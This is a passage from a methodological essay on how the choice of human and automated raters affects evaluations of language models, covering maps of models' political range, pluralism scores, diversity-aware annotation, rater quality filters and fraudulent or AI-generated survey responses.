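| Model only, demographic prompt | 13.1 | 17.5 | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| Correction with 200 random human ratings | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correction with 200 targeted human ratings | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having human ratings at all. Targeting those ratings reduced the error for the oldest group by 0.4 points but tripled it for the youngest. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not consistently beat random sampling on average, and recommend it for groups that models represent poorly.

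The team does not report how accurate a plain average of the 200 human ratings alone would have been. If about a third of ratings count as offensive, as in their data overall, a rough calculation puts that average's error at about 7 points for the oldest group and 4 for the youngest. The model's ratings therefore seem to have helped a little when the team sampled people at random. With targeted sampling, the estimate for the youngest group was probably less accurate than a plain average.

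The "true" averages in this test come from only 1,000 ratings and may not represent the groups well. Men in this sample rated comments 0.19 points more offensive than women did, but Pei and Jurgens found a gap of only 0.02 points in the full data.

Targeting can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked this on three more datasets. They found no reliable difference between groups for irony or for hate speech about Brexit, so they did not try targeting on those two. For sarcasm, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. Targeting increased the number of ratings by Black raters from about 23 to 32, but the error for that group fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 points. A developer can make the same check after the first 100 human ratings and keep sampling at random if the errors look similar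 across groups.

Even when it works, the method estimates a group's average over a collection, not its view of any one text. In the politeness test, the targeted version used about 12 ratings from people aged 50 and over. That may be enough to adjust an average, but a developer who wants to know which texts older readers object to still has to ask them about each text.

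## Who should judge the limits of what a model can express

The choice of judges also matters when researchers want to know which political positions a language model will express in its writing. Two chatbots may both answer political questions from the centre, but one may write a persuasive essay for almost any position on request, while the other keeps returning to centrist views. This difference matters to a student preparing for a debate, or to a voter who wants to read the best case for a policy they oppose.

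In political theory, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas people find acceptable to express at a given time. A model's Overton window is the range of political positions it will express when asked. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a proposal for evaluating language models, treats the width of this window as separate from the model's average position.

### From requests to a map

To map a model's window, researchers choose a set of positions, ask the model to write several texts supporting each, and have coders judge every text. They mark a position as reached if enough of the texts count as expressing it.

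Coders decide where a text lies on the map, for example whether a call for higher taxes on the rich is far left or only moderately left. They also decide whether a text counts as expressing the requested position. If a model asked to argue for abolishing the minimum wage writes four paragraphs in favour and one on the harm to low-paid workers, one coder may accept this as an argument with a caveat, while another may reject it as a balanced overview. If most of the model's essays on the topic look like this, only the first coder's map will include the position.

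### The windows of 27 models

*PRISM* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2024) introduces a method of asking models for essays instead of opinions. (It is unrelated to the dataset of chatbot conversations also called PRISM.) On average, the 21 models tested refused 13% of direct questions, compared with 1% of requests for essays.

*POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) used this method to map the windows of 27 models. Each model wrote essays on 62 propositions from the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from liberal to authoritarian. The models wrote first with no assigned role, to show their default positions, and then as each of eight extreme personas, such as a left-wing authoritarian. The paper reports over 17,000 essays, but nine sets of 62 essays from 27 models would total only 15,066, and the abstract mentions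 28 models.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rated how strongly each essay agreed or disagreed with its proposition, and noted refusals. The team converted each persona's ratings into one point on the compass and used these points to draw the window, without setting a cut-off for each position. The window's size is the percentage of the compass it covers. The table shows some of the results, on scales from −10 (left or liberal) to +10 (right or authoritarian).

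| Model | Default, economic | Default, social | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Llama 4 | −6.4 | −4.7 | 50.6% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | −6.6 | −6.9 | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 had almost the same default position, but GPT-4's window was eight times as large. A single score for political bias would miss that difference. Eight of the 27 windows covered more than half of the compass (the paper's text gives seven). Most models defaulted to left-wing and liberal positions, and few would produce arguments for strongly authoritarian positions or for right-wing economics combined with social liberalism. Newer models generally had larger windows, with Llama's growing from 1.7% of the compass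 in version 2 to 50.6% in version 4. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the figures describe models from 2025 and earlier.

A model can have a small window without refusing requests. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 rated 52% of Claude 2.1's essays as neutral and only 1% as refusals. Claude 2.1's tiny window in the later study may depend largely on where the judge drew the line between a balanced essay and a supportive one. A model may also lack the skill to argue as a given persona, which would produce the same map as unwillingness. Each model wrote only one essay per proposition and persona, so the study did not measure how much the windows would vary if the models wrote new essays.

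### What the check on 248 essays shows

To validate GPT-3.5's ratings, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi both judged 248 of the essays. They report "binary" agreement of 90.3% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.807. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, so a lopsided mix of answers did not inflate the agreement. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 usually recognised whether an essay was for or against a proposition, at least as these two readers understood it.

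It provides less evidence about the size of the windows, which also depends on how strong the agreement or disagreement in each essay is. Suppose strong agreement moves a persona twice as far from the centre as mild agreement. If two judges agree on the direction of every essay, but one rates them all as strong and the other rates them all as mild, the second judge's window is half as wide and half as tall, with a quarter of the area. The paper reports no separate check of rating strength.

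The sample also contained only about nine essays per model, too few to test the limits of what each model can express. The two readers were the researchers who designed the study, both at universities in Glasgow. Their agreement with GPT-3.5 cannot show whether a conservative voter, a trade unionist or a reader in another country would rate the essays the same way. In the 2024 study, the two human annotators had discussed and resolved their disagreements about direction before the comparison with GPT-3.5, so the kappa of 0.774 measures how well GPT-3.5 matched their agreed answers, not how often two people judging alone would differ.

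### Voters, believers and targeted groups as judges

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) asked models to write statements as people with a given background and opinion, such as a liberal who wants a larger army. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the requested opinion or its opposite. The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels for 1,200 statements, 100 for each of 12 opinions, and found agreement of 0.808, measured by kappa.

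That figure is almost identical to the one in POW, but agreement among the people was much lower, with an average kappa that ranged from 0.06 to 0.59 across the 12 opinions. Some of the low values reflect skewed labels, because nearly all the statements supported the requested opinion. Still, a model can match the combined human label well even when individual readers often disagree.

The 35 annotators lived in the US, spoke fluent English and had voted in a presidential election. The study does not report their political views, so readers cannot check whether left- and right-leaning annotators placed the statements differently. Annotators had to write a justification only when their answer differed from GPT-4's, which may have raised agreement with GPT-4. Agreeing took less work, and annotators could tell from this requirement which answer the researchers expected.

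One statement supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 grouped it with the views of people who want a path to citizenship, while the human annotators thought the strict conditions made it more typical of someone who favours tougher enforcement. Both readings are reasonable, and the choice between them affects whether the model that wrote the statement appears to have expressed the requested view.

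Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, avoid asking outsiders to decide what counts. Participants write down their own view on a question, read each model's answer, and rate from 1 to 5 how well it represents their perspective. They also vote on each other's statements, and the team uses these votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A view counts as covered if its group gives an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is

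coverage = number of views covered / number of views found

and the OvertonScore is the average over all questions. For gun control, for example, the team found six views and one model covered two of them, so its coverage was 0.33. Unlike POW, this measures how many views fit into a single answer, not how many a model will express on separate requests.

In an early version of the study, Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 100 people in the US (30% conservative, 30% moderate, 30% liberal and 10% other). Each person answered three of 30 questions, so each question had about ten respondents. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest of the eight models. The full version had 1,208 participants and 60 questions, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. The top model probably changed more because of the new questions than the new participants, since o4-mini still came first on the 15 political questions and DeepSeek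 V3 led on the 45 about everyday values.

Even with 1,208 participants, some results depend on very few judges. About 60 people answered each question, and on political questions they split into almost ten groups on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered one of four views on diversity programmes, and only one participant held that view. That person's rating therefore raised the model's coverage on that question from 0 to 0.25.

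In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) compared judges from different backgrounds more directly. Annotators decided whether a chatbot had broken rules against hate speech and stereotypes in conversations aimed at particular racial and gender groups. Annotators from the targeted group said the hate speech rule was broken in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators (p < 0.01). For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which did not differ significantly. The paper also combines the results for both rules, but its text and table give different rates for the other annotators (30% or 39%), and neither is consistent with their rate of 41% on each rule.

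The annotators' written reasons suggest that the groups differed over what counts as harm. Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often cited a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to judge the chatbot's response harmless. Annotators must also decide how much a disclaimer matters when a model adds one to a political essay. However, these groups were judging harm, and people may differ less when they judge which side an essay supports.

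### Three coders, three windows

In this invented example, a model writes ten essays for each of seven positions. Three coders with different politics decide how many of the ten express the requested position, and a position counts as reached if at least six do.

| Requested position | Left-leaning coder | Centrist coder | Right-leaning coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Left | 7 | 8 | 9 |
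| Slightly left | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Centre | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Slightly right | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Far right | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Total accepted | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The "far left" essays call for public ownership of railways and a wealth tax. The right-leaning coder finds these proposals radical, while the left-leaning coder considers them ordinary left-wing policy and places most of the essays under "left". Many of the essays at the right-wing end present their arguments as what "some people believe". The left-leaning coder accepts these essays because they contain the arguments, but the right-leaning coder rejects them on the grounds that nobody who held the view would write that way.

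Judged by the left-leaning coder's labels, the model can express views from left to far right. Judged by the right-leaning coder's, it can express views from far left to slightly right. Each coder would conclude that the model censors their own side. But each of the three coders accepted 55 of the 70 essays, so comparing their average acceptance rates would show no difference.

Real coders might differ less, or in the opposite direction. The example fits the finding that Republicans see a stronger left-wing slant in chatbots' answers than Democrats do, but that finding is about ordinary answers, not essays written to order.

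### Why edges move when averages do not

A few changed ratings make no difference near the centre of a window, where most essays count, but near an edge a single changed rating can decide whether the position is reached. Suppose a coder accepts each of ten essays independently with the same probability, and at least six must count for the position to be marked as reached. If a stricter coder lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance of marking the position as reached falls only from 99.8% to 96.7%. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces the chance from 63% to 38%.

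Some of the results from Liu and colleagues are close to the cut-off. When they asked chat versions of Llama 2 to write as someone who denies that women running for office face higher standards than men, 50.2% of the statements supported the requested opinion. With a cut-off of 50%, that position counts as one the models can express, but it would not if a handful of the supporting statements were labelled differently.

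Random mistakes can also move edges inwards without changing the average. Assume that every answer moves a persona the same distance and that a judge misreads the direction of a share e of the essays. A persona's measured distance from the centre is then its true distance multiplied by

1 − 2e

because each mistake both removes a correct answer and adds a wrong one. If GPT-3.5 was wrong in all of the 9.7% of cases where it disagreed with the two authors of POW, this factor is about 0.81. The window shrinks by that factor in both directions, so its area falls to 65% of the true value. A window that really covered 60% of the compass would appear to cover 39%. A model whose default position is in the exact centre would stay there, since mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. More essays would make the measured window more stable but would not restore its true size.

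### Union, intersection and median

Researchers with several coders' maps need a rule for combining them. The union includes every position that at least one coder marked as reached, while the intersection includes only those that all coders marked. The median takes the middle coder's judgement for each position, which with three coders means that two must agree. In the example, these rules give three different windows:

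| Rule | Combined window | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Far left to far right | Which positions does any coder recognise? |
| Intersection | Left to slightly right | Which positions do all coders recognise? |
| Median | Far left to right | Which positions does the middle coder recognise? |

The union suits a search for possible harm, where missing a text that one group recognises as hateful could have serious consequences. The intersection suits a company that wants to promise users of every political background that its model can argue for a position. Both become less reliable as the number of coders grows. Suppose each of five coders has a 10% chance of wrongly marking a position as reached. The union then includes that position 41% of the time, and the median less than 1% of the time. If each coder has a 10% chance of overlooking a position the model does reach, the intersection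 omits it 41% of the time.

The median is a sensible default for comparing models because occasional mistakes have little effect on it. But when the pool is unbalanced, it mainly reflects the larger group's views, as a panel's majority vote does. Taking the median within each political group and publishing the resulting maps side by side avoids this problem.

A median can also hide sharp disagreement between raters. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine language models place Middle Eastern parties on scales from −10 to +10, including one for whether a party opposes or supports the regime. For Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew the Syrian government and then replaced it, five models gave scores of −10 or −9 and four gave scores of +7 or +8. The median is −9, but if one of the five had given a high score instead, it would have been about +7. The models agreed on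 the facts but differed on whether "the regime" meant the old government or the new one. Gara therefore publishes a measure of spread with the median, and shows a range when raters diverge sharply.

### The case for varied coders

The argument for using several coders of varied background has five premises:

1. A map of a model's window depends on coders' judgements about where each text lies and whether it counts.
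2. Careful coders sometimes make these judgements differently, and some of the differences are related to their politics or group membership.
3. Small differences in judgement can move the edges of a window even when they leave its average unchanged.
4. Coders who share a background cannot reveal differences that would appear only with other coders, however well they agree among themselves.
5. People use these maps to make claims about what a model will express to a general public, whose members have varied backgrounds.

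Therefore, researchers who make such claims should use several coders of varied background and report how far their maps differ.

The first premise describes the method, and the third follows from the arithmetic above. The fourth is also hard to dispute, because similar people may agree because they share a blind spot. The fifth holds for public audits but not for every use. A company checking whether its model follows an internal policy needs coders who understand the policy rather than a cross-section of the public.

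The second premise is the weakest. There is good evidence, including Weidinger and colleagues' results on hate speech, that background affects some ratings of offence and harm. There is much less evidence on whether it affects judgements of which position a text expresses. Readers can often recognise a view that they reject, so political differences in this task may be small. The argument is therefore a reason to test for an effect of background, but it does not establish that the effect is large.

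The evidence also supports using different judges for different parts of the task. People who hold a view are well placed to judge whether an essay expresses it properly, which is the approach Poole-Dayan and colleagues take. They may be less suited to judging how extreme the essay is, since they may see their own position as moderate. A mixed group should make that judgement, preferably without knowing which persona the model was playing, because labels can influence coders' answers. Each group needs several members because background is a poor predictor of any one person's ratings.

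### Would a strict codebook make background irrelevant?

A codebook could specify how extreme each policy is and whether an essay with a disclaimer still counts. If coders follow it closely, their own opinions should matter less. An experiment by Röttger and colleagues supports this, since detailed rules greatly raised agreement on hate speech.

Gara tested how written definitions affect the scores language models give political parties. Two models scored the parties first with only the names of each scale's ends, then again with full definitions. The definitions changed scores by an average of 1.79 points on the 21-point scale and narrowed the average gap between the two models by 11%, from 2.81 to 2.50 points. In a comparison with eight models, the gap narrowed by a similar amount, from 2.43 to 2.12 points.

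Most of the gap remained, and better definitions may not close it on some questions. Three more language-model coders examined the 22 cases on the regime scale with the most disagreement. They attributed 64% of the disagreements to interpretation, such as which government a party's stance referred to, and only 18% to confusion about the definition. These raters were all models, so the figures do not show how people of different backgrounds would respond to the same definitions.

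Weidinger and colleagues gave annotators a written policy, but members of the targeted group still found more hate speech than outsiders did. Annotators also disagreed about how to interpret the policy, such as whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50.

A stricter codebook could settle questions such as whether an essay with a disclaimer counts as expressing a view. But if it never accepted such essays, all coders would record the same narrow range of views for the model, whether or not that rule was right. Codebooks therefore work best when people of different backgrounds apply them. If those coders agree on what the model can express, researchers can reasonably stop paying for a varied group.

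### Do more coders add noise?

Adding coders can bring in mistakes as well as new perspectives. Someone unfamiliar with economic policy may misjudge where an essay on tariffs falls, and the low agreement among annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues shows how inconsistent people can be. Such errors are a serious problem for the union and the intersection, which become less accurate as careless coders join. Independent mistakes affect the median less as the number of coders grows.

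A fixed budget strengthens the objection, because money spent on a second coder for each essay could instead pay for more essays. That is a better use of the money when coders almost always agree. They probably agree less near the cut-off, so a sensible compromise is to use one or two coders for clear cases and a larger, varied panel for positions close to it.

Researchers also have to separate noise from real differences in perspective. If left- and right-leaning coders disagree about the limits of what a model can express, part of the disagreement may come from careless work in one group, so researchers should have coders rate some essays twice to check their consistency.

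### Does one fixed judge make models comparable?

If a different panel judges each model, nobody can tell whether a wider range of views comes from the model or from the panel. A single automated judge avoids this problem and costs little. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to test models trained to represent more views in one answer. The judge predicts how well each answer would represent particular people, and a view counts as covered if the average predicted rating among the people who hold it is at least 4.

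The comparison is fair only if the judge makes similar errors for every model. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions. The table shows each model's OvertonScore calculated from human ratings and from Gemini's predictions.

| Model | Human ratings | Gemini's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 |
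| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.289 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.282 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises from seventh place to first, while GPT-4.1 drops from fifth to last. The same judge assessed both models, but its errors favoured one over the other.

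The study reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and automated scores, which seems inconsistent with these changes. The correlation is that high because the team replaced the human ratings of one model at a time, so each automated ranking still used human ratings for the other seven. The rank correlation between the two columns in the table is only about 0.26. Much of the difference comes from Claude, and the 0.26 estimate is imprecise with only eight models, but it is a better guide to what would happen if a developer used only the automated judge.

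The cut-off for counting a view as covered also affects how the models rank. Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it in steps from 4 to 3.6 and compared each new ranking with the original. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.64 on the full set of questions, which corresponds to about five of the 28 pairs of models swapping order. The top three models stayed the same.

Researchers can compare models without relying on a single judge. A fixed panel of varied people can rate all the models in a study, with each person seeing a similar mix of outputs from every model. An automated judge can then track changes between human studies, as long as researchers regularly check its errors for each model and each group of readers. These checks would also show whether the judge favours its own writing. Liu and colleagues avoided this risk by not using GPT-4 to write any of the statements it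 judged, whereas in POW, GPT-3.5 rated its own essays along with the others.

### Redrawing the map with different coders

No study appears to have given the same outputs to human coders of different backgrounds and used each group's labels to redraw the limits of what a model can express. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. Four met their criteria for measuring how well models cover the range of human views, and none of these measured coverage separately by country or demographic group. The review's strict criteria may have caused it to miss relevant work, but it is the best available evidence of the gap.

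The closest existing studies each lack part of the test. Weidinger and colleagues compared targeted groups with outsiders but did not map a range of positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recalculated scores with a different judge, but they replaced human judges with a model instead of comparing groups of people.

Azzopardi and Moshfeghi have released their code and data, so the missing experiment should be fairly easy to run. Three left-leaning and three right-leaning coders could each rate the 558 essays from one model, 3,348 ratings in total, without seeing the personas. The researchers would draw one window per group, then shuffle the coders between groups to see how far the windows differ by chance. Six coders are too few for a convincing test, so a full study would need more, each rating a share of the essays. If the real windows differed no more than the shuffled ones, political background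 would probably matter little for this task, and researchers could choose coders mainly for care and consistency.

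## Recruiting and documenting a varied pool

Suppose a team wants to label 250 chatbot replies about politics and religion, 40 of them about Islam, as harmful or not. Whether the labels are meaningful depends on the team's choices before, during and after recruitment.

### Whose judgement, and which traits

The team first has to decide whether the labels should represent the judgement of people trained in a company's policy, of the US public or, for the 40 replies about Islam, of Muslims.

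Expert and varied pools can label the same content differently. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) compared safety experts with a varied pool of 630 people on about 1,000 AI-generated images. For about 25% of the images, most experts chose "safe" but the varied pool considered the image unsafe. The team had favoured images that experts disputed, so the share would probably be lower in an ordinary collection. In DICES-350, the experts were stricter than the crowd, so neither kind of pool is always more cautious.

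Every trait with a quota multiplies the number of groups to fill. Rastogi and colleagues balanced their pool by two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, which makes 30 groups of about 21 people. Age had almost no effect on its own. On a harm scale from 0 to 4, the three age groups averaged 0.96, 0.96 and 0.97. Men averaged 0.85 and women 1.08, while white raters averaged 0.77 and Black raters 1.20. But a trait that has little effect on the averages can still matter in combination with another. The GRASP ratio, which compares agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, was 1.38 for young Black raters and 1.12 for Black raters as a whole.

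No team can set quotas for every combination of traits, so it makes sense to choose traits connected with the content. For replies about politics, the team could recruit 28 Democrats, 28 Republicans and 28 independents, which is enough to detect an average gap of 17 points, according to the earlier power calculation. It can record age, gender and relevant attitudes without setting quotas for them, since demographics are only a rough guide to anyone's views.

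Recruitment platforms fill quotas from stored profiles, which may be out of date. *Determining the Relationship Between People's Explicit and Implicit Preferences* used Prolific quotas for LGBTQ+ identity and political orientation, then asked participants about both again. Some had filled in their profiles years earlier, and the final sample did not match the quotas exactly. A team that recruits annotators by party should therefore ask about party again and recruit a few more people than the quotas require.

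### Who rates which reply

If all 84 people rate all 250 replies, the team needs 21,000 ratings. Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, propose a cheaper method:

1. A varied pool rates a small pilot set, and everyone rates every item in it.
2. For each type of content, such as religious or political, the researchers find the group that most often chose "unsafe".
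3. Five people rate each remaining item, and at least three of them come from the group that was most sensitive to that type of content.

They simulated the method 1,000 times with the ratings in DICES-350, using 50 conversations as the pilot and 300 as the main set. For comparison, they drew five people at random from the same pool. A conversation counted as unsafe if at least 10% of the full pool had rated it unsafe. A panel of five flagged a conversation if at least one member had rated it unsafe. In the table, recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the panels flagged, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that were unsafe.

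| | Random assignment | Diversity-aware assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Precision | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| Share of all conversations flagged | 76.1% | 79.6% |

The precision figures are less impressive than they look because 92% of the conversations were unsafe by the 10% rule. Flagging every conversation would therefore give 92% precision and 100% recall.

Most of the gain in recall also comes simply from flagging more conversations. Of the conversations the random panels left unflagged, 79% were unsafe, so flagging another 3.5% of the dataset at random from these would have raised recall by about 3.0 points. The method raised it by 3.5 points. Matching groups to content seems to have added only about half a point, and the rest comes from choosing people who flag more readily.

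Parrish and colleagues point out that their method needs 7,500 ratings, compared with 42,000 if everyone rates everything. But the pilot uses 6,000 of them. With the same 7,500 ratings, random assignment could have given each of the 350 conversations about 21 raters instead of five. The study does not compare its method with this alternative.

The costs for the 250 replies follow the same pattern. The table's figures are based on an assumed 30 seconds per rating and pay of $15 an hour, before platform fees.

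| | Everyone rates everything | Pilot, then targeted panels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot ratings | None | 84 × 50 = 4,200 |
| Main ratings | 84 × 250 = 21,000 | 5 × 200 = 1,000 |
| Total ratings | 21,000 | 5,200 |
| Working time | 175 hours | 43 hours |
| Pay | $2,625 | $650 |

The team could skip the pilot and give every reply 21 raters, seven from each party, for about the price of the second design. That is probably better for only 250 replies. A pilot makes more sense for a large collection, such as 10,000 replies, where it would add 4,200 ratings to a main set of about 50,000.

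Labels used to compare models may need more raters per reply. In simulations by Pandita and colleagues, the best number of raters per conversation in DICES rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of error when they accounted for each rater's habits across conversations.

### Repeating the study with new people

Even a well-balanced pool is only one sample of people, and another might produce different labels. Aroyo, Díaz and colleagues at Google collected data that can be used to check this in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*. They had 96 people in India and the US rate 990 chatbot conversations, then had another 96 people rate them four months later. In each round, 40 people rated each conversation, answering 24 questions about safety and one about whether the conversation made sense.

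Nineteen people took part in both rounds. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average person gave about 10,300 answers per round, so someone with ten contradictions could be very consistent and someone with 3,199 very inconsistent. The paper does not report how many questions each person answered twice, so readers cannot convert these counts into rates.

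The paper also does not compare the first pool's labels with the second pool's, so it shows that some individuals were inconsistent but not whether a new pool would reproduce the labels. The votes within the second round give some indication. On about a quarter of the conversations, "safe" and "unsafe" each got between 15 and 25 votes. When opinion is evenly split, two random panels of five give opposite majority labels half the time, so small panels would often disagree on these conversations even if they came from the same pool.

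The abstract reports significant differences between raters from different platforms, but in the results section the differences between the two recruitment pools are not significant. DICES-990 may still allow the missing comparison, because it appears to combine the two rounds. They involved 96 + 96 − 19 = 173 different people, the same number as in that dataset.

A team with 250 replies could test whether recruiting different people changes its ratings by having 21 new people each rate the same 50 replies, for a total of 1,050 ratings. It would then measure how often a panel of ten from the old pool disagrees with a panel of ten from the new pool, and how often two separate panels of ten from the old pool disagree with each other. If the old and new panels disagree no more often than the two old panels, recruiting different people has made little difference.

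### Removing careless raters but keeping dissenters

Many teams look for careless raters by checking who disagrees with everyone else, which can remove the people a varied pool is meant to include. Suppose 25 of the 250 replies offend everybody, 75 offend only one small group, and 150 offend nobody. A careful member of that group agrees with people outside it on 175 replies, or 70%. Someone who clicks "not harmful" every time without reading agrees with people outside the group on 225, or 90%. A filter based on percentage agreement would remove the careful person first.

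In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters for bad raters on two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified them. DICES-350 had 19 bad raters out of 123, and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers had 40 out of 207. The first filter measures each person's average agreement with the others, using Cohen's kappa. The second, MACE, is a statistical model that estimates how often each person gives the true answer. The third, CrowdTruth, also measures agreement but makes allowances for ambiguous items.

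The researchers measured how accurately each filter sorted good raters from bad. Removing a good rater lowers accuracy as much as removing a bad one raises it, so a filter beats removing no one only if more than half of the people it removes are bad raters. No filter met that threshold on the survey at any setting. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters. They worked best when removing 2% to 4%, which is at most five people and would leave most of the 19 bad raters in the pool. Removing more people eventually pulled the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters.

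The filters failed partly because they are designed to detect random answers. Most bad raters had answer patterns like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Only two datasets were suitable for the test, and the original researchers may have misjudged some raters, but the result is a good reason not to exclude people for disagreement alone.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding questions with known answers and recording how long people take. Repeating some items also helps. The table shows what a team could expect from different kinds of rater if it included three plainly harmful and three plainly harmless replies as checks, and showed ten of the ordinary replies twice.

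| Rater | Six obvious replies | Ten repeated replies | Agreement with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with common views | Correct | Mostly the same answers | High |
| Careful, with unusual views | Correct | Mostly the same answers | Low |
| Always clicks "not harmful" | Three wrong | Always the same answers | Often high |
| Clicks at random | About three wrong | About half the same | Low |

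The two careful raters differ only in the last column, so who stays should not depend on agreement. Someone who always gives the same answer would pass the repeats but fail some of the obvious replies, provided those include both kinds. Someone clicking at random would get all six right less than 2% of the time.

The repeats are better for studying the replies than for removing annotators. In the study by Abercrombie and colleagues, annotators gave the same answer again only about three-quarters of the time on disputed items, so two or three changes out of ten are normal. The replies used as checks must have answers that are obvious to every group. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about a reply in a trial run, using it as a check would exclude people for their politics.

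### False identities and AI-written answers

A recruit may also lie about belonging to a group. Pew Research Center reports that bogus respondents in online polls, who answer untruthfully or carelessly to collect rewards, disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2023 comparison with reliable benchmarks, errors for these groups were on average nearly twice as large as for the whole population. Pew suggests that people may claim these identities because researchers are looking for them. If so, setting a quota for a scarce group could attract impostors.

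Studies of small groups are especially vulnerable to impostors when they offer payment to anyone with a link. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a survey of people who use devices to help them speak, kept only 53 of 692 responses after checks. Harden, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Preventing Fraudulent Participation in Qualitative Research*, describe suspected impostors in health studies that offered $50 gift cards to American Indian, Black and Latino participants. Some refused to turn on their cameras in online discussions. In South Dakota, some wrote "I identify as American Indian", whereas a tribal member on the staff said that local people usually name their tribe. Such clues can reveal an impostor, but relying on them could also exclude a genuine member who writes in an unexpected way.

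Impostors usually make groups look more alike. If a quarter of the "Republicans" are really people who answer like Democrats, a 17-point gap between the parties shrinks to about 13. The gap shrinks by the same amount if a quarter of each group let the same chatbot answer for them.

The share of survey answers that come from AI depends heavily on the platform. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) used five tests to look for AI agents that complete a whole survey. The tests included checking typing patterns, adding invisible instructions that only software would read, and asking questions that AI can answer but people usually cannot. They first gave the tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail them.

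| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The figure for Prolific did not differ significantly from the figure for people tested in person. Some of the failures elsewhere may come from people who pasted text or looked up answers rather than from AI agents, but the tests may also miss people who use a chatbot to improve their own answers.

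Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use in surveys from July and August 2025. They flagged participants who copied text from the survey and also pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once for every open question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. A single copy or paste is weak evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but treats this as a possible sign of AI use, not a measurement of it.

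Some researchers think careless people are a bigger problem than software. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman suggesting that poor data on Mechanical Turk came mostly from humans. Those studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before AI agents that could complete surveys were widely available, so they are weak evidence about the problem today.

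Annotators rate the 250 replies by clicking, which leaves no text to examine. The team could ask everyone to explain one or two of their ratings and record whether they type or paste. Comprehension questions are also useful, even though chatbots can answer them. In the study by Xu and Malkin, only 67% of the suspected AI users got one right, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. Blocking copy and paste worked badly on Mechanical Turk, where about 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

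The team can discourage false claims of identity by asking about party and religion in a general questionnaire before revealing whom it wants to recruit. Checking claims against official records is riskier. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods and found that matching people to voter files increased error because it removed genuine respondents.

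### Privacy and the burden on small groups

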